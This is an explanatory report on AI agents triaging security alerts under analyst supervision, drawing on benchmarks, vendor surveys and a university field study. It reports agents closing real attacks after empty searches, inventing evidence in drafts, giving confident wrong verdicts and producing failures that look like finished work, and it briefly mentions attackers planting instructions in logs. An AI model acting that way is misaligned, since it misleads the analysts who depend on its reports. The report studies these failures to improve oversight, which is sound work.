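# Security analysts as supervisors of AI agents: workload, judgement and accountability in the security operations centre

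## What do security analysts do, and why is routine alert work going to agents?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Larger companies, public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure run their own or buy the service from an outside firm. Much of the daily work is checking alerts, which detection tools send when activity matches a suspicious pattern. Analysts used to do this with the help of fixed scripts. By late 2026 many SOCs had given part of it to AI agents, which are language models that choose and run their own searches and tool calls to complete a task. Analysts supervise the agents and decide the riskiest cases. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from companies that sell the agents, so it matters who funded each figure.

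### From first alert to forensics

The steps of the work are easiest to see in a real case. Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed an attack in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, using records from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research computing centre at the University of Illinois. At 03:42 on 10 November 2021, an attacker got into one of the centre's servers through a database account that had no password. No tool raised an alert. Two minutes later, the attacker downloaded three files to the server and began using it to probe other machines. The centre's network monitoring tool then sent its first alert, because the server had contacted 250 outside machines within five seconds.

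Alerts of this kind go to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from across the organisation and lets analysts search them. The NCSA's SIEM received 17,839 network alerts that day, 1,101 of them from this attack. The next step is triage, an initial check that ends in closing the alert or passing it on. Here it took almost three and a half hours. At 07:11 an analyst recognised the attack and blocked all traffic to and from the server. This was containment, which means acting to stop an attack, for example by disabling an account or cutting a machine off the network.

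The analyst acted early in the investigation, the gathering of evidence to establish what caused an alert. Outside security vendors did not confirm that one of the downloaded files was malicious until about 08:10, and the team opened a ticket, the written record of the case. By evening the SOC had blocked outside access to the same database software on other servers. The copy of the server needed for forensic analysis was not ready until 23 December.

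Larger SOCs traditionally divide this work among three tiers. Tier 1 analysts, usually the most junior, triage alerts and escalate what they cannot close to tier 2, which investigates. Tier 3 hunts for hidden threats and does forensics. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) use the same division in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* and add that analysts and managers often disagree about priorities and about how well the tools work. Some organisations handed off part of the tier 1 work long before AI agents existed. Crowley (2026) notes in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* that they often pay an outside firm to watch at night, or to do the first triage and escalate to internal staff.

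Alerts are the main trigger for a response, but not the only one. Of the SOC staff in Crowley's survey, 86 per cent said that alerts from endpoint tools (software on laptops and servers) trigger a response, and 77 per cent said that user reports do. At the NCSA, network alerts did not help reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022. Account owners noticed two of them, and other parties or tools detected the other two. Better triage of the network alerts, by a person or an agent, would not have found these four attacks.

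### Why most alerts are harmless

The same records give an unusually detailed breakdown of what sets off alerts. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the NCSA's network monitor produced 14.4 million alerts. Yang and colleagues traced 49 per cent of them to benign triggers, meaning that the detection rule worked correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. Another 27 per cent came from failed attacks, nearly all of them scans of the network for openings. The researchers could not explain 24 per cent. Successful attacks produced 1,114 alerts, or about 0.01 per cent of the total.

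Most of the benign triggers were mundane. Security firms that the centre had hired to test its defences set off 2.7 million alerts, and failures in the logging system set off another 2.6 million. A rule written to catch hijacked servers also flagged websites that outside partners legitimately hosted on the centre's machines. The most persistent apparent attacker in the data, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system and had never documented.

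Analysts elsewhere describe the same thing. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then questioned 21 in more depth. The practitioners complained of high false-positive rates (a false positive is an alert or verdict that treats harmless activity as an attack), but attributed most of them to benign triggers, such as a scheduled penetration test, rather than to broken tools. Better detection software does not remove these triggers, so even with automation, a person or system has to know when such a test is taking place.

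New technology adds to the noise in security alerts. *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that alerts related to AI use rose 685 per cent between February and June 2026, and that 94.1 per cent of them were noise.

The rarity of real attacks has a consequence that surprises most people who meet it for the first time. Take 100,000 alerts at the NCSA's rate, so that 10 come from real attacks, and suppose that a checker, human or machine, is right 99 per cent of the time on both kinds. It passes on 9.9 of the 10 attacks, which is very good. But it also passes on 1 per cent of the 99,990 harmless alerts, which is about 1,000 false alarms. The share of real attacks in what it passes on is

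9.9 / (9.9 + 999.9) ≈ 0.0098,

or just under 1 per cent. The checker has cut the pile by 99 per cent, and the person who receives the remainder still finds about a hundred false alarms for every attack.

Catching the last tenth of an attack would not help that person, but making fewer errors on harmless alerts would. At 99.9 per cent accuracy on harmless alerts, the false alarms fall to 100, and only at 99.99 per cent do they roughly equal the attacks. An overall accuracy figure does not separate missed attacks from false alarms, so a checker that closed every alert unread would score 99.99 per cent while missing every attack. Statisticians call the share of real cases the base rate. Ndichu and colleagues credit Axelsson with showing, some two decades ago, that when the base rate is low, even very accurate detectors produce mostly false alarms.

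The NCSA figure is a share of alerts, not attacks. All 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, and the database break-in alone produced 1,101 of them. The worked example assumes one alert per attack, but a noisy intruder can trigger a thousand, each a chance to catch the attack, while a quiet one may trigger one or none. The SOC also had only nine members and watched an unusually open research network, and the count leaves out alerts from endpoint tools. A bank would see a different mix of alerts, though it would be surprising if real attacks were common enough there to change the worked example's conclusion.

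### Alert fatigue

People who check thousands of harmless alerts start to check them badly. The usual name for this is alert fatigue, and Ndichu and colleagues give it a definition that a SOC could actually measure. They use three quantities:

- the false-positive rate, which they define as the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious;
- the uninvestigated rate, the share of all alerts on which nobody reaches a decision;
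- the loss of decision quality, the difference between analysts' accuracy at the start of a shift and their accuracy after some hours of it.

Fatigue sets in when at least one of these measures exceeds what a given SOC can tolerate, and severe fatigue often involves all three. The first measure is narrower than the usual definition of a false positive, which covers any alert about harmless activity, whether or not an analyst believes it. The third is the hardest to observe, so the survey relies on analysts' impressions, collected by Alahmadi and colleagues, and on practitioners' reports rather than hourly measurements of accuracy. How analysts cope is better known. They suppress whole classes of alert, skim by severity, or trust the tool's own severity score, and an attacker can go unnoticed as a result.

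The survey is the broadest map of research on AI for this problem. It covers work from 2015 to 2026 and includes 119 records, 87 of them core studies whose methods and results could be graded. Only 9 of the 87 used real SOC data or a working deployment. Another 65 used public benchmarks or detailed simulations, and 13 had still weaker evidence. Of the nine, one is the NCSA measurement, which tested no intervention, one is a vendor's trial of its own product, and one is a preprint from a single organisation. Four others share authors with the survey, which discloses the overlap; excluding them leaves five. The survey is itself a preprint, but its main criticism, that researchers have proposed far more than they have tested in real SOCs, would hold even if a few borderline papers were graded differently.

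### From fixed scripts to agents

Before language models, SOCs automated alert work with rules. The standard tool is SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response), which runs playbooks, fixed sequences of steps that start when an alert meets set conditions. A playbook might look up an internet address on a list of known attackers, block it and file a ticket. From 2020 the NCSA used a simpler tool of the same kind, a router that blocked addresses whose alerts matched high-confidence patterns. It handled 44.9 per cent of alerts without human involvement.

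That left about 13,800 alerts a day. If all nine team members had worked an eight-hour shift every day and done nothing but triage, they would have had about 19 seconds for each alert.

Rules could not handle the remaining alerts because they needed context that nobody had written down. To identify the benign triggers, Yang and colleagues had to go through the alert categories with two of the centre's analysts, build lists of exempt machines by hand, and sometimes ask users or administrators what a machine was doing. A playbook can cover such checks only if its author foresaw the need for them.

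Unlike a script, an agent can choose its next query based on the result of the last one. Faced with a scanning alert, it can look up which machine did the scanning, search the SIEM for what that machine did last week, check who owns it, and write up a verdict of benign, malicious or uncertain. Ndichu and colleagues also list running a suspicious file in an isolated environment and comparing the findings with reports on known attackers. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a test of this work, ALERT-BENCH, in which an agent receives one alert and must search a live SIEM before deciding whether to escalate. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes its system, which coordinates several language models inside a structured workflow, as not fully autonomous. Agents also make errors that scripts did not, such as inventing findings and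 following instructions that an attacker has planted in a log.

A SOC that uses an agent must also decide how much freedom to give it, and practitioners describe the options with two similar phrases. A *human in the loop* must approve an action before the system takes it, as when an agent recommends disabling an account and waits for an analyst's approval. A *human on the loop* watches the system act by itself and can stop or reverse the action, as when the agent disables the account at once and the analyst can restore it. One SOC can use both, letting the agent close routine scanning alerts by itself while an analyst approves every containment. The NCSA's analysts were already on the loop for a narrow class of actions taken by its router, which used no language model.

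Research has leaned towards autonomous systems. Ndichu and colleagues classify 55 of the 87 core studies as describing systems that screen alerts without human feedback as they run, 25 as describing systems that inform a human decision, and 7 as describing systems in which human and machine adapt to each other. They conclude that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions where security is at stake.

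### How far adoption had gone by late 2026

Some SOCs have adopted AI without waiting for that evidence. In *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, published by ITPro in November, Kelly (2026) reported on a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI agents for SOCs. The survey found that 39 per cent of respondents had AI in full production for tasks such as incident response and threat hunting. The figure was also 39 per cent for a separate question on autonomous investigations. According to the survey, 55 per cent of alerts are never investigated or validated, and only 2 per cent of organisations said they fully investigate every alert.

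Crowley's survey of 444 respondents for the SANS Institute, a security training company, is the best check on the vendor's numbers. SANS sells courses to analysts and the security company Horizon3.ai sponsored the report, so both have commercial interests too, but neither had agent sales that depended on the results. In the survey, 36 per cent of respondents had made AI or machine-learning tools part of a defined SOC workflow. Another 43 per cent used them informally, often as individuals and without agreed rules for checking the output. The 36 per cent is close to Dropzone's 39 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. "AI or machine learning" covers everything from an anomaly detector to a chatbot, so the SANS figure is only an upper limit on the share of SOCs with agents in their defined workflows.

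Two more vendors, both sellers of AI agents, paid for surveys in 2026. Crogl commissioned the Ponemon Institute to survey 649 practitioners in North America, whose organisations received an average of 4,330 alerts a day and investigated 37 per cent of them (CIO Dive, 2026). TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reported that 57 per cent of the organisations in that study with a SOC had deployed AI in it. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reported that Prophet Security's survey of 250 security professionals found a much lower share of neglected alerts, 28 per cent.

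The three estimates of the share of alerts that go unexamined range from 28 to 63 per cent, and all come from companies that sell products to address the problem. They probably differ partly because the surveys counted different things as an investigation. The range is too wide to support any particular figure. It is easier to believe that many alerts go unread, because the NCSA's volumes point the same way and the NCSA had no product to sell.

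Buyers are motivated more by speed and coverage than by saving money. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), 61 per cent named faster response and 52 per cent better round-the-clock coverage, while 12 per cent named lower spending on outside monitoring firms. Night coverage matters because attacks often begin when staff are away. More attacks on the NCSA began outside working hours than within them, and discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning.

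Analysts themselves want to hand over a narrower set of tasks. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) is a qualitative study of 25 practitioners across the full range of SOC roles. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis, which is the work an agent does when it investigates and closes an alert.

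## How does an agent investigate an alert, and where does it fail?

An agent reads the alert, decides what else it needs to know, runs a search or another tool, and reads the result. It then either searches again or gives a verdict with its reasons. The difficult part is choosing where to look and judging when it has looked enough, because an alert rarely contains enough information to explain what happened.

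### One alert, step by step

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, by researchers at Virginia Tech, North Carolina State University and Google, includes a condensed record of one investigation. The investigation began with an alert that the user rebecca.blake had logged in to a mail server from an address inside the organisation's network. The detection tool gave the alert a severity of 3 out of 15.

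Such an alert omits almost all the information needed to judge it. An analyst would want to know whether the account often logs in from that address, whether failed attempts came just before (a sign of password guessing), and whether the same address did anything else unusual. The agent had four kinds of search for answering these questions. It could find other alerts by rule, machine and time, follow a user name or address through the security records, count alerts over a period, or look for spikes and rare combinations. A fifth tool matched identifiers to machines. The agent wrote each query itself, and a poorly chosen search term or time window could return nothing even when the relevant records existed.

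The records showed seven successful logins to the account from that address within three minutes. The agent concluded that this was too fast for a person and that a script was using valid credentials. It proposed to escalate the alert as an attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95. The agent was wrong. A mail program that keeps reconnecting produces the same pattern, and the agent had found no failed login, outside address or other sign of an attack.

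That mistake would have wasted some of an analyst's time. Closing an alert about a real attack can do far more harm, and common agent designs made that error much more often in the researchers' tests.

### Five ways of organising the reasoning

For ALERT-BENCH, the researchers replayed four days of recorded logs through the SIEM to produce the alerts. The main sample held 1,247 alerts, 225 from an attack and 1,022 from ordinary activity.

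The researchers ran every alert through five common ways of organising a model's reasoning, all with the same tools and the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. That model dates from April 2025 and was well behind those a SOC could buy when the results appeared in October 2026.

| Approach | How it reaches a verdict | Most tool calls allowed | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches, then decides in one pass | 3 | 91 (40.4%) |
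| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search | 5 | about half |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 15 | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 7 | about half |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising | 10 | 158 (70.2%) |

Of the five approaches, the simplest missed the fewest attacks. Chain-of-Verification missed the most, although it processed more than six times as much text per alert. All five had the same searches, and only 26 of the 225 attack alerts got past all of them, so the logs were not the main obstacle.

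### Why the agents closed real attacks

The records of all 6,235 investigations show that agents closed attack alerts more often when their searches found nothing. ReAct closed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3 per cent when at least one did. Direct-Prompt was the least affected of the five, but it still closed 80 per cent of attack alerts when it found nothing.

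The agents treated an empty result as a reason to close an alert, although it only means that one particular query matched no records. Together, the five approaches closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records at all, and 211 of those (18.4 per cent) were attacks. Attacks made up almost the same share of the whole sample (18.0 per cent), so finding no records was almost no evidence that an alert was harmless. The habit is easy to overlook because most alerts are harmless, so most of these closures were correct. In a SOC where real attacks are far rarer, nearly all such closures would be correct.

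Some of the pattern may reflect harder cases, since an attack that leaves few traces will produce more empty searches whoever runs them. But ReAct found no records more often than Direct-Prompt did, and the two agents used evidence about equally well once they had some. On the 120 attack alerts where both found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79.

Asking an agent to check its own work, using either Self-Refine or Chain-of-Verification, made its verdicts worse. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 wrong. Chain-of-Verification changed 157, correcting 25 and making 132 wrong. Self-Refine mostly turned closures into escalations, and false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification reversed many correct escalations, and the agent caught 67 attack alerts instead of 121. In 74 of the 95 Self-Refine changes, the agent retrieved no new records and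 changed its verdict after rereading the same evidence with its earlier reasoning still in view.

The agents also did no more work before closing an alert than before escalating it, although a closed alert usually gets no further review and an escalated one is checked again. The average number of tool calls differed by at most 25 per cent between the two verdicts. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned results before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one, and three of the other approaches also averaged fewer before closing.

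### AIDA: four roles instead of one

The researchers designed a system called AIDA around these findings. It splits the investigation among four roles. The Strategist plans the searches and proposes a verdict, citing its evidence. The Executor, which is ordinary software with no language model, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. The Adversary receives the proposed verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. The Judge then gives the final verdict or orders another round of searching, up to a limit of three rounds.

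In AIDA, the Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To close one, it needs positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or an investigation thorough enough to justify stopping.

The Strategist wrongly judged the mail login to be an attack. The Adversary objected that the records showed only successful logins from an internal address, and that only their frequency suggested an attack. The Judge agreed and closed the alert.

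AIDA, tested on the same 1,247 alerts with the same model, missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1 per cent). It escalated 18.4 per cent of all alerts to humans, compared with 8.5 to 14.0 per cent for the five simpler approaches. AIDA's rate is close to the 18 per cent of alerts that came from an attack, and only about 12 of its 230 escalations were false alarms. An investigation took 12.7 seconds on average and cost about 11 cents.

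AIDA escalated about 1.2 per cent of the harmless alerts. In a real queue with the NCSA's base rate, that would still mean more than a hundred false alarms for every real attack.

It is also doubtful that the four roles account for most of the system's performance. The researchers tested the system with some roles removed on a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them from the attack. The Strategist alone missed 4 attack alerts and raised 5 false alarms. The full system also missed 4 but raised only 1 false alarm, and it processed more than five times as much text. In the main test, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist would have escalated. The Judge never caught an attack that the Strategist would have closed. When GPT-4.1 played the roles, the Judge never ordered a second round of searching.

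AIDA's low miss rate must therefore come mainly from the Strategist, and its instructions are a likely reason. The researchers told it to treat a missed attack as worse than a false alarm and to try other searches when one found nothing. They also told it that the alert's own content may be the only sign of scanning or reconnaissance. They had adjusted the roles' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same attack scenario.

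The warning about reconnaissance applies to this test because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from an attacker probing a web server for hidden directories and weaknesses in WordPress, a common publishing system. AIDA missed 3 of those 220 alerts and 4 of the other 5, including one of the two about an attacker gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few to give a miss rate, but a SOC needs to catch steps like gaining administrator rights.

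A second scenario had a wider range of attacks, including password cracking and data theft. About 20 of its 337 alerts came from the attack, and AIDA missed one of these. The Strategist had searched for a web path that the attacker requested only once, during a long sweep of other requests, and the search returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge reviewed the same limited evidence and agreed to close the alert. Both scenarios come from one family of public datasets, so AIDA's performance on a working SOC's alerts remains unknown.

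### Results from other agents

Amazon's agent escalates alerts much more readily than the agents in ALERT-BENCH. In *SIR-Bench*, Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026), who all work for Amazon Web Services, tested it on 794 simulated cases in cloud accounts, built from 129 patterns in internal incident records. They do not name the model behind the agent. The agent recognised 97.1 per cent of the attacks, missing 14 of 475. It rejected 73.4 per cent of the false alarms and escalated the other 85 of 319, though the paper's breakdown by attack type works out at a rejection rate of about 69 per cent.

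The paper compares these results with general SOC data, in which human analysts supposedly detect 85 to 90 per cent of attacks and reject 70 to 80 per cent of false alarms. No analysts worked through the same 794 cases under the same conditions, so the test cannot show that the agent does better than human analysts.

The paper's measure of depth is more useful to a supervisor. For each attack, security engineers listed the facts that a thorough investigation should find beyond those in the alert, such as which other accounts the attacker reached. The agent found between 18 and 42 per cent of these facts, depending on the type of attack. It did worst on malicious files, because the logs it could search covered actions in the cloud account but not the programs running on each machine.

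Dividing the work among specialised agents also helped in an earlier system, but it slowed investigations. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) compared such a team with a single agent that had the same tools, using investigations from real SOCs. The team had a false-positive rate of 14.2 per cent, compared with 24.9 per cent for the single agent, but its median time per alert was 152 seconds rather than 45. Several of the paper's authors work for Fluency Security, a vendor, and the main results do not include a rate of missed attacks.

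### Do stronger models fix it?

Newer models do very well when given the right evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), a study with Canadian government funding, tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both newer than GPT-4.1, on 55 attacks and 80 false alarms. GPT-5 missed 3 attacks and escalated no false alarms, while Claude missed 1 attack and escalated 7 false alarms. But each alert came with the recording of network traffic that explained it, so the models did not have to find the evidence themselves, which is the step where the agents in ALERT-BENCH went wrong.

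*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) also tests how well models search the logs. In July, the researchers asked current models 31 questions about two known attacks and gave them access to the logs in a SIEM. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6 earned between 84 and 94 per cent of the points. However, the exercise has been public since 2017, and Opus 4.8 earned half the points without access to the logs, probably because it had seen the answers in training. Fable 5's result is more convincing because it earned 88 per cent with tools and only 15 per cent without them.

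More searching did not produce better answers. DeepSeek v4 Flash made over seven times as many tool calls as Opus 4.8 but earned 73 per cent of the points, while Opus earned 94 per cent. Every question concerned a real attack, so the exercise could not test whether a model would have closed the alert.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, November 2026) tested a strong model, Google's Gemini 4, in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on what Google has published about its systems. The model decided which alerts analysts would see. It cut false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the earlier detection stages had found. A version that could investigate with tools closed every alert for 9 of the 39 and let through 9.3 false alarms a day. The models never cited an event that was missing from what they had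 received, so invented evidence did not cause these misses.

Canale then limited what Gemini 4 could decide. A fixed rule sent the alerts with the highest risk scores straight to analysts, and the model could close the rest only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9. The earlier detection stages in this version also gave it cleaner alerts. Gemini 4 missed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its verdict, but it missed 4 of 23 on three fresh simulated periods. This is one author's simulation, with far more attacks than a real company would see, so the rates may not carry over to real companies. Still, the misses are evidence that the missed attacks in ALERT-BENCH were not only a weakness of an old model.

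A larger model does not guarantee a better agent either. When the ALERT-BENCH researchers ran AIDA with other models, the small Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 on the 300-alert subset, while GPT-OSS 120B, more than ten times its size, missed 39 per cent of the attack alerts.

### Which errors a supervisor will see

Analysts notice false alarms, because they have to work on them and find out that they were harmless. They can also see when an investigation breaks off. Jajodia and colleagues set longer investigations, covering 25 incidents and 229 questions, and GPT-4o gave up on 26 per cent of the questions. GPT-5 almost never gave up, but it ran out of turns on 4 per cent and gave a wrong answer on 15 per cent, so about three quarters of its failures looked like finished work. An early mistake could also lead to later ones. A model that failed to extract a malicious file from the network traffic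 then got the later questions about that file wrong.

An agent can also escalate an alert correctly but report only part of the attack. If it has found less than half of what the attacker did, as happened in every category of SIR-Bench, an analyst who relies on its report could disable one stolen account and leave another in use. The analyst is at least looking at the case and may find the rest. Attackers can make any of these errors more likely by planting text in the logs that an agent reads.

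Wrong closures are hard to notice because the agent gives reasons for them, as it does for correct ones, and usually nobody reopens them. Analysts can still catch the attack if another alert from it reaches them. In Canale's first three simulated periods with the fixed rule, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but an analyst still received another alert for each of those attacks.

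An agent's internal disagreement is a poor guide to which closed alerts a supervisor should check. In AIDA, the Adversary role rates the strength of its objection to each proposed verdict from 0 to 1. In the main test, it scored its objection at 0.8 or higher in the 31 cases that the Judge overturned, and at 0.2 or lower in all the others, including the seven missed attacks. The 31 overturned cases were all harmless alerts, so a supervisor who reviewed only those would have found none of the missed attacks.

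## What did analysts do when an agent joined a working team?

A benchmark such as ALERT-BENCH measures what an agent concludes about an alert, but not what an analyst does with that conclusion. The fullest record of what analysts do comes from the SOC of a large university. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how two doctoral students took jobs there as tier 1 analysts, built an agent for the work, and compared the reports it drafted with those other analysts filed. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research paid for the 14 months of fieldwork, so no vendor's sales depended on the results, but the researchers were judging their own tool.

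### An agent built inside the SOC

The SOC employs 10 to 20 student analysts at a time, each for 10 to 20 hours a week, along with two full-time analysts and two managers. The doctoral students worked regular shifts and noted how analysts spent their time. Most of it went to moving values between systems, and little to deciding whether an alert was an attack. A typical ticket contains an outside internet address. The analyst looks up that address's reputation, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it, matches the machine's network address to a physical device, and finds out who owns the device.

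The researchers' agent took over these lookups and drafted the report. It used the ReAct approach, like one of the agents tested in ALERT-BENCH. For most of the study it ran on GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small open model installed inside the SOC so that sensitive data stayed on the university's network. All its tools were read-only, so it could fetch a ticket or search a log but could not close the ticket, disable an account or change anything else. A bad investigation could therefore do harm only if an analyst signed the report.

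Each draft contained a verdict, a recommendation and the supporting evidence, in the format of the SOC's own reports. The analyst could question the agent, ask for more searches, or ignore the draft.

At first only the two researchers used the agent. For the last four months they opened it to analysts whom the managers considered experienced, all with at least six months in the SOC. Six analysts ran 108 tickets through it between 29 April and 31 July 2026, and three of them ran 100 of those. They used it voluntarily and picked the tickets themselves, perhaps favouring those they expected it to handle well. The results therefore describe a few experienced volunteers working on tickets they chose, and could be quite different in a SOC that sent every alert to an agent.

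### What the analysts kept and what they changed

Analysts used the agent's draft in their closing reports on 98 of the 108 tickets (91 per cent), word for word on 35 and in part on 63. They wrote the other 10 reports themselves.

The researchers also scored how similar each draft was to the final report. The median was 96.7 per cent, but even a report written from scratch scores about 50 per cent because it names the same machines and addresses. Analysts tended either to keep a draft almost unchanged or to rewrite it heavily. They rarely argued with the agent, and on 91 tickets they sent it no message after the opening request. They discarded the draft text on 24 per cent of the tickets where they did step in, against 7 per cent of the rest. On 12 tickets they added by hand a device, user or other detail that the agent's tools had failed to find.

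Analysts accepted the agent's judgement much less often than its text. They kept its verdict on 72 tickets (67 per cent) and its recommendation on 74 (69 per cent). On the other 34, they deleted its proposed action and recommended none, usually leaving the rest of the draft almost untouched. They never added an action that the agent had not proposed. A SOC that measured acceptance by counting reused drafts would report a rate of 91 per cent, even though analysts changed the agent's verdict on a third of tickets.

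The disagreements follow a clear pattern once the drafts are sorted by verdict.

| Agent's draft verdict | Tickets | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Recommendation deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 | 10 |

Most of the changes turned an uncertain verdict into a benign one, and 15 of those 26 tickets came from a single detection rule. The rule looks for connections to a Cloudflare tunnel, a free service that makes a program on a private machine reachable from the internet. The service gives each tunnel an easily recognised web address made of four common words joined by hyphens. Attackers use such tunnels to control machines they have broken into, and the alert named one group that does. The agent could not find evidence to settle whether the connections were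 malicious or benign, so it called these cases uncertain.

The analysts knew that students at the university run their own devices and routinely set up tunnels, but that information wasn't in any of the agent's tools. A SOC manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* described the same gap at another organisation, where a model kept flagging the nightly backups as data theft because they were large encrypted transfers made at night.

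This local knowledge probably makes most of the closures correct. But it doesn't show whether a particular tunnel is harmless, and an analyst who closes every such alert because students use tunnels will also close the alert for an attacker's tunnel. The analysts didn't always treat tunnels as harmless. One told the agent to "change the report to block trycloudflare", the domain the tunnels use.

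On 26 tickets, analysts deleted the agent's stated doubt and filed the alert as benign. These are probably the same 26 tickets that went from uncertain to benign, although the researchers do not match them up. The analysts may have had good reasons for being sure, but without the doubt in the report, people who later review the closed alert or have to answer for the signed ticket cannot tell that the search left a question open.

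In seven cases the agent judged the activity malicious and the analyst judged it benign. The researchers considered only one of these a clear error by the agent. In that case, a Windows machine had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their internet address. The alert fired because some password-stealing malware uses such sites, and the alert included a link to an analysis of one malware sample as background reading. The agent reported that sample as though it had been on the machine.

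The other six were matters of judgement. In four, the firewall had already blocked incoming traffic that matched a known attack pattern. The agent called the traffic malicious because of the pattern, and the analyst called it benign because nothing had got through. In the NCSA's records, Yang and colleagues had a separate category for failed attacks. Such a category would have removed much of the disagreement here.

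The top row of the table shows that analysts accepted all 38 of the agent's benign verdicts. This is harder to interpret, and it matters because a wrong benign verdict lets an attacker stay. All 38 may have been right, since most alerts are harmless, or analysts may look less closely at a draft when it recommends no action. We can't tell which from this study, because nobody investigated the tickets independently and the analysts could see the agent's draft when they decided. Measuring how many errors an analyst would catch requires an experiment with known errors.

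### Evidence that an analyst can check quickly

In the first four weeks, the analysts ran only three tickets through the agent. The early version gave its lookup results as text, which the analysts would not rely on even though it was correct. One insisted on repeating every query by hand, which defeated the purpose of having an agent. The analysts told the researchers that they always attached screenshots from the original tools to their own reports.

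The researchers therefore changed the software so that each lookup also opened the matching web page and took a screenshot. The first ticket with screenshots came on 28 May, and analysts kept at least some of them on 95 of the 105 tickets from then on. Over the last four weeks of tracking, which ran into August, analysts used the agent on 48 per cent of all SOC tickets, and in the busiest week on 65 per cent.

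Banstola and colleagues conclude that adoption depended on verifiability, meaning that an analyst can confirm a finding without redoing the work. This is plausible, because a model can invent a sentence about what a reputation service returned, but the screenshots came from ordinary software that the text-only model could not imitate. The size of the effect is less certain. Three tickets are far too few for a baseline, the analysts were getting used to the agent, and the researchers were on hand throughout to help. The researchers also added a new report layout in July, after which use rose again.

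Many of the practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* also wanted to see a model's reasons and sources before trusting it. Two doubted that this would be enough. One had found that a model's citations are not always reliable, and the other that a model can argue persuasively for a wrong answer. Screenshots deal with unreliable citations because they show the source itself, but they do much less about persuasive arguments for wrong answers.

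The agent's screenshots also cannot show that it looked in the right place. A screenshot of an empty search is genuine even if the query was badly written, and in ALERT-BENCH agents most often closed real attacks after empty searches. An attentive analyst can sometimes spot the problem. One of the university's analysts saw a screenshot with no results and told the agent that it had found nothing because it had searched only one set of logs. It is unknown how often the analysts looked that carefully. They attached at least one screenshot of their own to 51 tickets, about half the total, so they had evidently gathered some evidence themselves on those. On the rest, they may have checked the agent's work without leaving a trace, or not checked it.

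The two researchers who coded the transcripts found one case in which the agent invented evidence. On a ticket about a tunnel, it named a web address as suspicious. The address had the usual form of four words joined by hyphens, but it did not appear in the alert or in any search results. The draft did not distinguish it from a real finding, and the analyst discovered it was invented only by asking where it had come from. The agent also called a tool incorrectly twice, but each time the tool returned a visible error.

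The researchers take this catch as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant, but one case cannot show how often analysts would notice an invention. The setting also encouraged caution, because management had not officially approved the agent and analysts used it at their own risk. The researchers wonder how much trust would change if a SOC formally adopted such a system.

### Analysts who wrote their own instructions

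The university's analysts could edit the system prompt, the standing instructions for how the model investigates and lays out its report. They could save several versions and switch between them. Some wanted every outside address checked before the agent looked at the internal logs, while others wanted it to identify the machine first and stop if the traffic had an ordinary explanation.

Analysts used their own prompts on 55 tickets, where the median similarity between the draft and the final report was 98.2 per cent. On the 38 tickets that used the original prompt, it was 69.8 per cent. Banstola and colleagues argue that analysts trust the output more when they have shaped the agent's behaviour.

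Formatting may explain much of the difference. An analyst who tells the agent to use their preferred layout has less to rewrite, whatever they think of the findings. The researchers' own revised prompt supports this reading, since it changed only the report's layout and the median on the 15 tickets that used it was 94.2 per cent. The comparison also mixes different analysts and months. It does show that analysts will put effort into adapting an agent when they can do so without a programmer, and a SOC may value that even if trust has little to do with it.

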